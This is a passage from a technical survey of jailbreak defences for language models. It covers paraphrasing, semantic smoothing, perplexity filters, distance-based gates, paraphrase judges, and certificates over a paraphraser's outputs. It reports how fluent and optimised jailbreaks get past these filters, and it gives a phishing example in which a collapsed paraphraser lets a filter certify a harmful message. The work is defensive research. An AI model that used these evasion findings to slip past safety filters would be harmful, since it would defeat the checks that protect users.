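
Even spelling correction stopped most of the gibberish attacks, which suggests that they depended on their exact characters. The fluent attacks were harder to stop. Paraphrasing seems to stop 60% of them in the second column of figures, but that test probably overstates its effect. Without a defense, the same attack on the same model succeeded 100% of the time in that column and 76% in the next, so the prompts in the second column had apparently been chosen because they worked. Many of them may have only just worked,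 and a small change in wording could make those fail.

When PAIR targeted the defended system directly, paraphrasing lowered its success rate from 76% to 64%, a difference of six requests out of 50 that could easily be due to chance. Summarising lowered it to 38%. A summary can drop the story around a request, and the model is then more likely to refuse what is left.

Summaries also harmed ordinary instructions the most. The network seems to avoid this trade-off, with a 34% attack success rate and hardly any loss on ordinary instructions. It uses the more destructive transformations when a prompt looks like an attack.

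### Semantic smoothing on newer models

In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested semantic smoothing on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The prompts were fluent text, with no short passage that could be removed to make them harmless, and nobody had adapted them to the defence. The defence made seven rewordings of each prompt and took a vote.

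| Model | No defence | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

The mean rose from 13.33% (80 of 600 conversations) to 16.00% (192 of 1,200). If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.8 to +6.1 percentage points, which includes zero. Comparing within each model removes the large differences between models and narrows the interval to about 0 to 5.3 points. Both intervals are approximate because the same 100 prompts recur throughout. On either calculation, the rise is at most borderline statistically significant.

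Results for the perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, also help to judge the noise in the success rates. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records in its test, so it should not have changed those rates. Yet the mean fell by 1.8 points, Phi-4 dropped from 24% to 11%, and Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%. A separate rule, based on token ratios, filtered 803 of the records and may explain part of the fall, but it can't explain the rise, since blocking prompts doesn't make a model answer more of them. Success rates in this experiment evidently moved by several points for reasons unrelated to the defence.

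The results are therefore weak evidence that semantic smoothing makes models less safe, but better evidence that it failed to help. Only Granite and Phi-4 could show a benefit, because the other four models refused every prompt without a defence, and attacks succeeded more often on both when smoothing was used. A reduction as large as the one Ji and colleagues reported would have been clear despite the noise. However, Pratap and colleagues only considered defences that need no additional training, so their version probably lacked the network that chooses transformations. In the 2024 tests, PAIR attacks succeeded 44% of the time when transformations were chosen at random, compared with 20% when the trained network chose them.

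Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between preserving a prompt's meaning and disrupting an attack. A fluent attack works through its meaning, so a rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the attack. They had predicted that the copies of any one prompt would tend to be all safe or all unsafe, and the votes followed that pattern. They did not check whether the rewordings were faithful, so their evidence for the explanation is limited to the votes and the success rates.

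A related defence hides 30% of a prompt's tokens and has the model fill the gaps. The remaining text of a role-play prompt largely determines the missing words, so the model can rebuild the attack. In the same experiment, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite, a statistically significant drop. It rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4, but that change was not statistically significant.

### Whether rewording helps the attacker

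Pratap and colleagues suggest a paraphraser may occasionally help an attacker by finding a wording the model has not learned to refuse. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea more cleanly, using 370 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. They sent each request to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five versions: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

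On average, paraphrasing a plain request made little difference to how often the models replied unsafely. Across the five models, 12.4% of the original requests and 11.1% of the paraphrases received an unsafe reply. A language model classified 91.9% of the paraphrases as keeping the intent of the request. If those drew unsafe replies as often as the originals and the rest drew none, the expected rate would be 11.4%, close to the observed 11.1%.

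Replies changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe reply in their original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Random variation doesn't explain this, because sending the original five times never changed the outcome on the two models Zhou and colleagues checked. In a separate set of harmless prompts, the models answered 6% to 18% as written but refused them in at least one other version.

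These figures also measure coverage on hostile text, which few studies do. Testing a single version of each request found, on average, 53% of the requests that drew an unsafe reply in at least one of the five versions, and testing three found 85%. A request can be worded in many more than five ways, so the true coverage of one version is probably lower.

Rewording can also weaken an attack. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), repeatedly replacing words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts cut their success rate from 4.9% to 1.4% against a model behind a guardrail. Part of the drop came from the model, since 42% of the reworded prompts that got past the guardrail succeeded, compared with about 71% of the originals. The replacements were meant to make the prompts look less like known attacks, and the paper suggests that they also removed some of what made the prompts effective. It does not report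 how many of the reworded prompts kept their meaning.

### The conflict between disruption and faithfulness

A paraphrasing defence works when k, the share of rewordings that keep the attack working, is close to zero. A certificate over paraphrases needs faithfulness, f, close to one. Whether a paraphraser can satisfy both depends on whether the attack works through its meaning.

| Attack | What the paraphraser returns | Is the attack disrupted? | Is the meaning kept? |
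|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The request without the string | Usually | Yes, to a human reader |
| Gibberish | The request with an invented instruction | Usually | No, something is added |
| Fluent | A full rewording | Seldom | Yes |
| Fluent | A summary without the story | Often | No, something is missing |
| Either | A refusal | Yes | No |

With gibberish, k can be low while f is high. ChatGPT came close to this in the 2023 test, since it kept the request and dropped the string. Even then, the certificate would be easy to misread, because the original prompt need not belong to the perturbation set. Vicuna answered only 5% of the paraphrased attacks, so a certificate that it refuses every paraphrase would often be true, but it answered 79% of the original attacks. The certificate is useful if the system always discards the user's text and responds to a paraphrase. If the system only checks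 the paraphrases and then responds to the original, it would approve many attacks that work.

With fluent attacks, k and f rise and fall together. Suppose a model is vulnerable to a role-play prompt and the paraphraser is faithful. The model then answers most of the rewordings, so the system can't certify a refusal. This correctly shows that the model is unsafe on this prompt, but the paraphraser has failed as a defence. If the paraphraser instead strips out the role-play, the model refuses and the user gets no harmful answer. A certificate of refusal over those outputs would be true, but it would cover only the bare request, not the role-play attack or an attacker's hand-written rewordings of it.

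A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a paraphraser is good enough for a certificate. For fluent attacks, it may even suggest that the paraphraser isn't good enough. Judging the paraphraser requires measuring how often it preserves the meaning of hostile prompts. Jain, Ji and Pratap and their colleagues all report how often attacks succeeded after rewording, but none reports what share of the rewordings kept the meaning. The nearest figure is the 91.9% from Zhou and colleagues, but it comes from translation software working on plain requests, not a safety-trained language model working on jailbreaks.

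## Whether automatic checks can detect a paraphraser's failures

A system could check for bad paraphrases automatically and withhold the certificate or the answer when it finds a problem. An input check tests whether the text is unlike those the generator handles well, and an output check tests whether a particular rewording kept the meaning. Neither can replace the other. GPT-4o turned "if" into "exactly when" in ordinary theorems that no input check should flag, while a good model may reword an unfamiliar text correctly.

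### Perplexity of the input

The simplest input gate uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text x made of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The gate stops any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Some evidence suggests that perplexity measures familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, an open model, correlates highly with how often their word sequences occur in its training data.

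Jain and colleagues tested the perplexity filter against gibberish attacks on five models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their dataset, so that only the added string could trigger the filter. It let through 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four. A stricter version, which scores the prompt in windows of ten tokens, let none through. The plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 8.9%, with rates ranging from about 2.5% to 16% across models. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter with a 6.3% false-alarm rate would stop about 63 ordinary prompts for every attack.

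Jain and colleagues consider that drawback too serious for a filter that discards prompts. They suggest sending flagged prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing. This spares most ordinary users the loss of quality that paraphrasing causes. The arrangement suits a certificate over paraphrases poorly, because the paraphraser then receives mainly the text it is least likely to handle well.

They also let the attacker optimise for both low perplexity and success. At the largest perplexity weight that still left the attack useful, almost every string passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share passing the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. The filter held up fairly well mainly because the optimisers of 2023 were poor at meeting both goals at once.

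An attacker who writes fluent prose doesn't need an optimiser. The perplexity filter that Pratap and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful attacks. The records come from only 100 different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent records would be. Even so, zero detections in 100 independent prompts would rule out a detection rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Pratap and colleagues found that the attacks' perplexity was no higher than that of harmless text, and conclude that no threshold could catch them without blocking most ordinary prompts.

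### Confidence in the output and distance from familiar text

Another possible check is the perplexity of the generator's own output, as a measure of its confidence. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this on a summariser trained on BBC news and an English–French translator. They scored each gate by its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect gate scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, output perplexity scored 0.424, so the summariser tended to be more confident on these unfamiliar articles than on BBC articles. One of its common failures on CNN articles was to return "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. A generator can give such a stock sentence a high probability, in which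 case this gate would let it through.

Their alternative measures how far the input lies from the training data inside the model. The encoder turns each token into a vector, and the average of these vectors, z, represents the text. After fitting a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the averages of the training texts, they compute the Mahalanobis distance

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

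which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training texts vary little. They then subtract the same distance measured from a broad collection of web text. A positive result means that the input looks more like general text than like the training data.

| Domain given to the translator | AUROC, output perplexity | AUROC, relative distance of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.392 | 0.389 |
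| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.840 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.957 |
| Software | 0.343 | 0.959 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 |

The distance works well except on legal text, which shares more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set does. Missing legal text did little harm here because the translator handled it well. The gate measures familiarity rather than reliability, so it could just as easily stop text that the generator handles well.

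Averaging the token vectors also loses information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so distances between averages can't separate the groups. Their method instead learns which tokens to weight. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, the share of unfamiliar texts wrongly accepted in summarisation fell from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7%. In translation, it fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. Ren and colleagues note that translation datasets differ less from one another because the texts are single sentences. Paraphrasers often work on single sentences too, so the translation result is probably the better guide to how well the method would work for them.

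*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested a published score, adapted to inputs, using small models of 0.4 to 4 billion parameters. The score seemed to separate spam from normal messages, with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 among messages of similar length, so the score had mostly been measuring length. The same control for length lowered the AUROC on jailbreak prompts from 0.836 to 0.455.

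The other problem is that distance can rank the groups backwards. On hate speech, distance from normal text scored 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.644 with the same features. A group's average squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. Suppose normal texts are centred on the reference point with a spread of 9, and hostile texts are centred 2 away with a spread of 1. The averages are 9 and 4 + 1 = 5, so the hostile texts appear closer to normal. Saghir found this pattern in hate speech, toxic conversations and irony. On spam, and in most tests on jailbreak prompts, distance ranked the groups correctly. A defender who has only familiar text to calibrate with can't tell which case applies to a new kind of attack.

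These gates also need a definition of familiar text. Familiar text was easy to define for a summariser trained on BBC articles. A general-purpose language model's training data includes a little of almost everything, and outsiders seldom know what is in it, so the defender has to choose a reference collection and hope that distance from that collection predicts bad paraphrases.

### Distance between a text and its rewording

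An output gate can also use embedding distance. An encoder E turns the original x and each rewording x' into vectors of length 1, and the gate rejects a rewording whose vector is too far from the original's. This only works if changes of meaning move the vector farther than changes of wording do. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, by George Koomullil of Ascendr, tests that condition in two pilot studies, with hypotheses and pass marks registered in advance. Both use Δ², introduced earlier, which is the squared distance from a text to its nearest meaning-changing edit (R²_sig) minus the squared distance to its farthest rewording (R²_inv). A positive value means the condition holds for that text.

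The first pilot used the 209 short questions mentioned before, each with 25 rewordings and 15 edits by GPT-5. The questions come from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The three judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three accepted 95% of the texts. The lowest kappa between any two judges was 0.887, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second pilot used 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens from the same benchmark.

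| Texts and encoder | Share with Δ² > 0 (95% interval) | Pass mark | Median Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 29.7% (23.4–35.9) | 80% | −0.070 |
| Questions, open mpnet encoder | 19.6% (14.4–24.9) | 60% | −0.109 |
| Paragraphs, OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 100% (94.4–100) | 70% | 0.390 |
| Paragraphs, open mpnet encoder | 98.4% (91.6–100) | 55% | 0.419 |

The condition usually fails on short questions. Koomullil explains that the encoders mainly follow surface form, and a negation or a changed date alters only one or two words of a 10-to-20-token question, while a free rewording alters most of them. With the OpenAI encoder and all the rewordings, Δ² was positive for 79% of questions when the edits swapped a named entity, 60% when they added a negation, and 38% when they changed a single attribute such as a date. When single-attribute edits were compared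 with free paraphrases alone, the figure was 45%, as reported earlier, or 34% with the open encoder. These figures are exploratory, and they are lowest for the small changes that matter most in technical text.

The test is strict, because one stray rewording among 25 is enough to make Δ² negative. A distance gate might therefore still catch many bad rewordings of a question that fails the test. But the test is also lenient in one way, because it compares distances separately for each text. If one text's rewordings reach a squared distance of 0.1 and its edits start at 0.2, while another's rewordings reach 0.4 and its edits start at 0.5, both texts pass, but no single threshold separates rewordings from edits in both.

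The result for paragraphs is harder to interpret than the percentages make it seem. When the edits changed a single attribute and the rewordings were free paraphrases, the median Δ² was 0.465. R²_sig must be at least as large as Δ², and for unit vectors a squared distance of 0.465 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.77. That is a surprisingly large shift for one changed detail among 110 tokens. The edited paragraphs may have differed from the originals in other ways, such as length, and those differences could explain the shift. The result also covers only 64 encyclopedia-style paragraphs, and language models wrote and judged every variant.

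The pilots also tested whether the largest distance among some of a text's rewordings could predict which of its other rewordings would change the top ten search results. Over 80% of the rewordings of questions changed the results, and the prediction scored 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the pass mark of 0.65.

### Paraphrase classifiers on unfamiliar pairs

A paraphrase classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same, the judgement an output gate needs. In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) trained such classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. RoBERTa, a standard language model of the time, correctly classified 80.6% of pairs from the training dataset or similar ones, and 58.4% of pairs from distant datasets.

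The classifier did worst on PAWS, where most of the non-paraphrases rearrange the same words, as in "the landlord sued the tenant" and "the tenant sued the landlord". After training on pairs of tweets, it labeled 45.5% of the PAWS pairs correctly. Its accuracy and F1 score both match those of a classifier that accepts every pair, so if it had been used to check a paraphraser's output, it would have approved every sentence that reversed who did what to whom.

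Zhou, Li and colleagues blame the non-paraphrases in the training data. Two sentences can differ in meaning in many ways, but each dataset contains only a few of them: related questions on Quora, swapped words in PAWS, poor translations in a third. They trained one model on paraphrases and another on non-paraphrases, and gave the second less weight when a sentence pair looked unfamiliar. This raised average accuracy on datasets unlike the training data, but only to 71.3%.

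Zhou, Li and colleagues used perplexity to judge familiarity. It worked better than embedding distances in their tests, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues found. Zhou, Li and colleagues scored the input with a separate model trained on the sentence pairs, while Ren and colleagues scored the generator's own output.

One version of the system used RoBERTa whenever a perplexity gate classified the pair as familiar. Trained on Quora and tested on PAWS, this version scored 54.3%, against 69.5% for the version without RoBERTa and 46.5% for RoBERTa alone. A mixture of the latter two would score 54.3% if the gate had passed about two thirds of the pairs to RoBERTa. The gate therefore probably failed to flag as unfamiliar most of the pairs on which RoBERTa did worst, since swapping words within a sentence leaves its topic and vocabulary unchanged.

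### Language models as judges of paraphrase

Most recent work uses a general language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. This can work very well when the texts are short. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a four-billion-parameter model to decide whether two brief answers are equivalent, such as "Poland" and "the early Polish state". It cites earlier work in which a model used this way matched people's judgements 98% of the time, and using a model almost 60 times larger changed the accuracy by only 1.4%.

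Whole sentences are harder to check. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write paraphrases and to filter them. They tested the filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, counting a rating of at least 4 out of 5 as the same meaning. Of the pairs the model accepted, 64% met that standard, and the model accepted 57% of all the pairs that met it. Its accuracy was 82%, but rejecting every pair would have been 75% accurate.

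These figures allow an estimate of how much such a judge would improve a set of paraphrases. The judge accepted a share r = 57% of the equivalent pairs and a = 10% of the others. If a fraction f of a generator's outputs is faithful, the fraction after filtering is

f·r / (f·r + (1 − f)·a).

Filtering raises f from 96%, as for a capable model on ordinary questions, to 99%. It raises f from 50% to 85%, and from 1%, as when a generator's output is no longer about the original subject, to about 5%. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same on text the generator can't paraphrase correctly.

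When one model both writes and judges paraphrases, it may approve its own mistakes. *PTEB* (2025), a benchmark for text encoders, uses Gemma 3 in both roles, and its paraphrases averaged 4.26 out of 5 for similarity. Judges from three other model families also gave the same paraphrases high scores, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the high average, though a minority of the paraphrases could still be bad. In *German4All* (2025), people checked a small share of a collection of German paraphrases. A model then scored about 131,000 pairs, and the researchers removed samples based on its scores. The model's scores for added information correlated significantly with human reports of invented content, but the correlation doesn't show how many bad paraphrases remained after filtering.

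None of these validations used jailbreaks, and there is reason to expect worse results on them. Pinneri and Louizos also studied guard models, which classify a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model, 36% to 75% of the responses it confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase it rated safe. Some of those paraphrases may have been safer than the originals, since they had passed only the imperfect filter just described. But scores also varied within sets of paraphrases that the researchers wrote and checked by hand. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. A classifier this sensitive to wording is a doubtful choice for checking whether a paraphrase has kept the original meaning.

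### Why detection is no easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting a suspicious input is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly. The result applies to changes measured by a distance, and it ignores a factor of two in that distance and any difference in the computation required.

If a detector labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the input, one can turn it into a classifier that is robust within ε/2. Given an altered input x̂ within ε/2 of x, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input the detector accepts. Such an input exists because x itself qualifies. Any input the search finds is at most ε from x, so the detector's label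 for it is correct. The search may take impossibly long, but researchers know of no way to gain robustness by using more computation, so a claim to have such a detector deserves as much doubt as a claim to have the classifier. When Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, and later work broke many of those detectors.

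The proof uses the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between the start and end of two steps is at most the sum of their lengths. It therefore applies to edit distance but not directly to a learned perturbation set. If x' is in S(x) and x'' is in S(x'), nothing limits how far x'' is from x in meaning, and x need not be in S(x'). So the theorem doesn't prove that gates on paraphrasers must fail, but it removes the main reason for expecting them to be easy to build. It applies fully whenever a defender measures the attacker's changes with a true distance.

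### What abstaining buys and costs

A gate that can't separate good inputs from bad ones may still rank them usefully. Ren and colleagues had their models abstain on the worst-scoring share of inputs and measured the quality of the rest. For summaries, combining output perplexity with distance gave better quality than either alone at almost every rate of abstention. The system first dropped forum stories and dialogues, which the summariser handled worst, and kept nearly all the news until it was abstaining on more than 30% of inputs. The rank correlation between the combined score and human ratings was 0.42, so the score ordered about 71% of pairs of summaries correctly, ignoring ties. Ranking at that accuracy can improve average quality, but it isn't enough for a certificate, which applies to a single input.

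When Pinneri and Louizos accepted only the pairs on which their judge was at least 98% confident, precision rose from 64% to 92%, but they accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. They accepted 24 pairs in total, two of them wrongly. At that rate, a system needs more than 100 faithful drafts to collect seven that pass. The drafts that pass are also likely to be those closest to the original wording, since those are the easiest to approve. The filter would then improve faithfulness but reduce coverage, and it would make the certificate easier to obtain.

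A copy of the input passes any test of faithfulness, so the gate needs a separate check for collapse. Counting the distinct outputs and comparing them with the input catches copies and repeated stock sentences, and takes very little compute. Inspecting the outputs cannot detect poor coverage, because the missing wordings never appear in them.

The harm done by abstaining also depends on who causes it. In Tramèr's definition, a detector succeeds whenever it rejects an altered input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead counts a rejection as a loss whose size depends on how far the input is from the original, and scores the system by the worst outcome an adversary can force, whether an error or a rejection. This suits a deployed service better, because someone who can slip an odd string into a shared document could make a gated system refuse to process it for everyone.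 Withholding only the certificate avoids that refusal, but the user then receives an answer with no guarantee on the inputs where one would be most useful.

### When the gate is another model

Let J be a model that accepts or rejects each rewording. The filtered perturbation set is

S_J(x) = {x' in S(x) : J accepts (x, x')}.

A proof over this set is as sound as before, but the set's contents now depend on two models. To conclude anything about real paraphrases from the proof, a reader has to trust J at this particular x, and J may be as unreliable on unfamiliar text as the generator it checks.

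The judge helps less if it tends to miss the same errors that the generator makes. Suppose 4% of the rewordings are unfaithful and J generally misses one unfaithful rewording in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the generator's errors, about 0.4% of all rewordings are both unfaithful and accepted. If J tends to miss the errors this generator makes, the figure could stay near 4%. Using a judge from another model family should help, but models trained on similar text may share errors across families, and an attacker can search for inputs on which both models fail. The same problems apply to a third model added to check the judge.

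By contrast, a rule-based check, such as a program that compares the numbers in two texts, works the same way on a jailbreak as on a school exercise, and a critic can see exactly which errors it catches and misses.

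## What a certificate means when the adversary chooses the input

A program that compares numbers works equally well on any text, but a paraphraser does not, and an attacker gets to choose the text. Let x be a text that a system handles correctly, such as a phishing message that a filter blocks. Let x' be an attacker's rewording of it, which ought to get the same answer. The case against relying on a certificate over a generator's outputs then has four premises:

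1. A certificate issued at a text covers the generator's outputs for that text.
2. A deployed system receives the attacker's text x', not the clean text x.
3. In a norm ball of fixed radius, if x' is near x then x is near x', so a certificate at x' reaches back to x. A generator's sets need not have this property.
4. The attacker can pick an x' for which the generator is unfaithful or collapses.

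If all four hold, a certificate at x' need not show that the system's answer to x' matches its answer to x.

Suppose the filter blocks "Your account is locked. Reply with your password to reopen it." An attacker makes the same demand in a mix of slang, misspellings and two languages. The paraphraser fails to preserve its meaning and returns seven versions of "Please contact us about your account." The filter passes all seven, along with x', and the system certifies the message as harmless. The certificate applies to those seven sentences, but not to the original message, which the filter would have blocked.

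The argument implies that someone reading a certificate at an attacked input can't tell from the certificate alone whether it is misleading. This doesn't mean that such certificates are usually misleading.

### What the certificate covers

The first premise follows from the definition of a certificate, since the generator determines what S(x') contains.

Some methods cover more than the generator's outputs. Casadio and colleagues, for example, draw a box around a set of rewordings, but the box's position still depends on those rewordings. In the phishing example, the box would surround seven polite requests to get in touch, and the demand for a password would probably lie outside it.

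The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier that gives every input the same label is always certifiably robust, though it may be useless.

### Certificates at clean inputs

If a tester certifies the classifier over S(x) for a clean text x, then h(x') = h(x) for any x' in S(x) that an attacker later sends, even though the system never sees x and no certificate is issued at x'. So if the certified accuracy on a representative clean test set is 70%, then for about 70% of clean texts, an attacker who has to pick rewordings from S(x) can't cause an error. This result doesn't depend on symmetry, so the third premise doesn't affect it, and it is the best reason to certify over a generator's outputs.

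Nothing confines the attacker to S(x), so a jailbreak can use wording that the defender's paraphraser would never produce. The 70% also describes a population of clean texts. When a particular x' arrives, the system can't tell whether it came from a text that passed or one that failed.

Systems that need an assurance about each message therefore certify what they receive. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe this as the standard use of a certificate. The system runs the certificate on each incoming input, which someone may have altered, then uses the prediction if the certificate succeeds and abstains if it fails. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn that a certificate used this way can't show whether someone has already altered the input, because altered inputs can be certified too.

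A guarantee at the received input can still be informative about the original. Balcan and colleagues design a learner that outputs a label and a reliability radius η for each received point z. If the original point was closer to z than η, the label is correct for the original. Before issuing the radius, the learner considers every classifier of a given type that fits the training data, and checks that they all agree on a single label everywhere within η of z. The guarantee holds if the correct classifier is of that type. A user can then tell whether the original would have received the same label, because a distance determines which originals are possible. For other kinds of change, the learner has to consider every point that the attacker could have turned into z.

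### When a certificate reaches back

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) gives the set of possible originals a formal definition. If U(x) is the perturbation set of x, the inverse set is

U⁻¹(x') = {x : x' is in U(x)}.

A certificate at x' is guaranteed to cover the original input only if it covers every x for which x' is in U(x). When U is symmetric, meaning that x' is in U(x) exactly when x is in U(x'), these inputs are the members of U(x'). Norm balls of fixed radius are symmetric because the distance from x to x' equals the distance from x' to x. Levenshtein balls are symmetric too, since insertions and deletions reverse each other.

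Some fixed rules are not symmetric. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can only insert tokens. If the attacker adds two words to a message, a certificate at the longer message that covers two more insertions doesn't cover the original, because getting back to it takes two deletions. The defender has to certify over deletions instead. This correction is easy because the rule for the attacker's changes and its reverse are both known.

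For a paraphraser, the inverse set contains every text that the generator could turn into x'. No formula describes it, and listing its members would mean running the generator on every possible text. Asymmetry can also arise in ordinary cases, such as the earlier example with a one-dimensional code. With the same radius ε, the code could move up to 6 from its centre at one input but only 0.6 at another. If x is the first input and x' is the second, and they are 2 apart on the same scale, then x' is in S(x) but x is not in S(x').

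The asymmetry sometimes helps the defender. A paraphraser that tidies slang into standard English may turn a slang version x' back into the original x, although it would never produce x' from x. The certificate at x' then covers x, even though a certificate at x would not have covered the attack x'.

Anyone who has both texts can test for this by running the paraphraser on x' and looking for x among the outputs. An auditor with a collection of attacks and the plain requests behind them could measure how often x turns up. None of the jailbreak studies described earlier reports that figure. The test is less useful in deployment, because the system doesn't have x. Language models also seldom reproduce a sentence word for word, so the auditor would need a way to decide which outputs are close enough to x, which in practice would be another model.

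A defender could even make the sets symmetric by construction. The method is to keep a rewording y only if the paraphraser, given y, returns x among its own outputs:

T(x) = {y in S(x) : x is in S(y)}.

Now y is in T(x) exactly when x is in T(y), so a certificate over T(x') covers x whenever x' is in T(x). With fixed lists of 25 rewordings, this requires 25 extra runs of the paraphraser per text. The requirement also helps detect one form of collapse, in which the paraphraser returns only a stock sentence for x'. The rewordings of that sentence won't include x', so T(x') is empty and the system can withhold the certificate. A paraphraser that copies x' would still pass, because x' is in S(x').

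But symmetry doesn't protect against an attacker who goes outside T(x). The attacker's slang message may have a symmetric set of other slang messages that doesn't include the original.

### A precedent from smoothing

Researchers have already studied a mathematical version of this problem in image classification. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) chose the amount of noise σ(x) separately for each image to maximise its certified radius. An image far from the boundary between two classes can tolerate more noise, which gives it a larger radius, while an image near the boundary needs less noise to keep the right label. They acknowledge that the usual certificate doesn't directly apply to the resulting classifier, because an altered image x' gets its own noise level σ(x').

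The usual proof starts from the probability p that a noisy copy of x receives the winning label. It then finds the worst classifier consistent with p, the one whose vote would change most at x'. If both points have the same noise level, that classifier has a flat boundary, which gives the usual radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* shows that when the noise levels differ, the worst classifier has a spherical boundary instead.

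A sphere does so much damage because noise in many dimensions has a nearly fixed length. If each of N values receives noise of standard deviation σ, the total length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√N. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so the length is about 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 22.2 for σ = 0.4, and it seldom differs from those figures by more than 1. Suppose a classifier answers B inside a sphere of radius 25 around x and A outside it. At x, with σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy gets A. At a point x' almost identical to x, with σ = 0.4, almost every copy gets B. No radius around x is safe, however small, even though the vote at x was nearly unanimous.

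*Intriguing Properties* calculates how similar the noise levels at x and x' must be. For a CIFAR10 image with p = 0.999, the method can't certify x' at any distance if the noise at x' is below 95.3% of the noise at x. For an ImageNet-sized image, which has nearly 200,000 values, the limit is 99.4%. Constant noise of 0.5 would give the CIFAR10 image a certified radius of about 1.5. If the noise is 0.5 at x but varies elsewhere, certifying even a radius of 1 requires noise of at least 0.477 at every point within that distance.

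There are several ways to repair the proof, and each restricts how the noise can vary. *Intriguing Properties* limits how fast it changes:

|log σ(x) − log σ(x')| ≤ r·||x − x'||.

At each distance from x, this gives a highest and a lowest possible noise level, and only those two need to be checked. In the experiments r was 0.01 or 0.02, so the noise could change by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance. The method did better than constant noise at the lower noise levels and generally worse at the highest.

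Alfarra and colleagues use a memory that stores each input the system has answered, together with the answer and the certified region. A new input that falls inside a stored region gets the stored answer, and the system trims any new region that overlaps an old one with a different answer. No such conflict arose in their experiments, but the guarantee still depends on the memory. The memory also makes answers depend on earlier inputs, so an attacker who submits x' first could in principle determine the answer for x.

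*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ vary freely between distant inputs but requires it to be constant around each one. A second smoothed model chooses σ, and its certificate gives a distance R_σ from the input x within which σ stays the same. If the ordinary certificate at that noise level has radius R, the ordinary proof applies within the smaller of R and R_σ, because the system uses the same σ there as at x. If the two certificates can be wrong with probabilities α and β, the combined one is wrong with probability at most α + β. The second model adds about 60% to the computation. On CIFAR10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 20% higher in relative terms than with earlier input-dependent methods.

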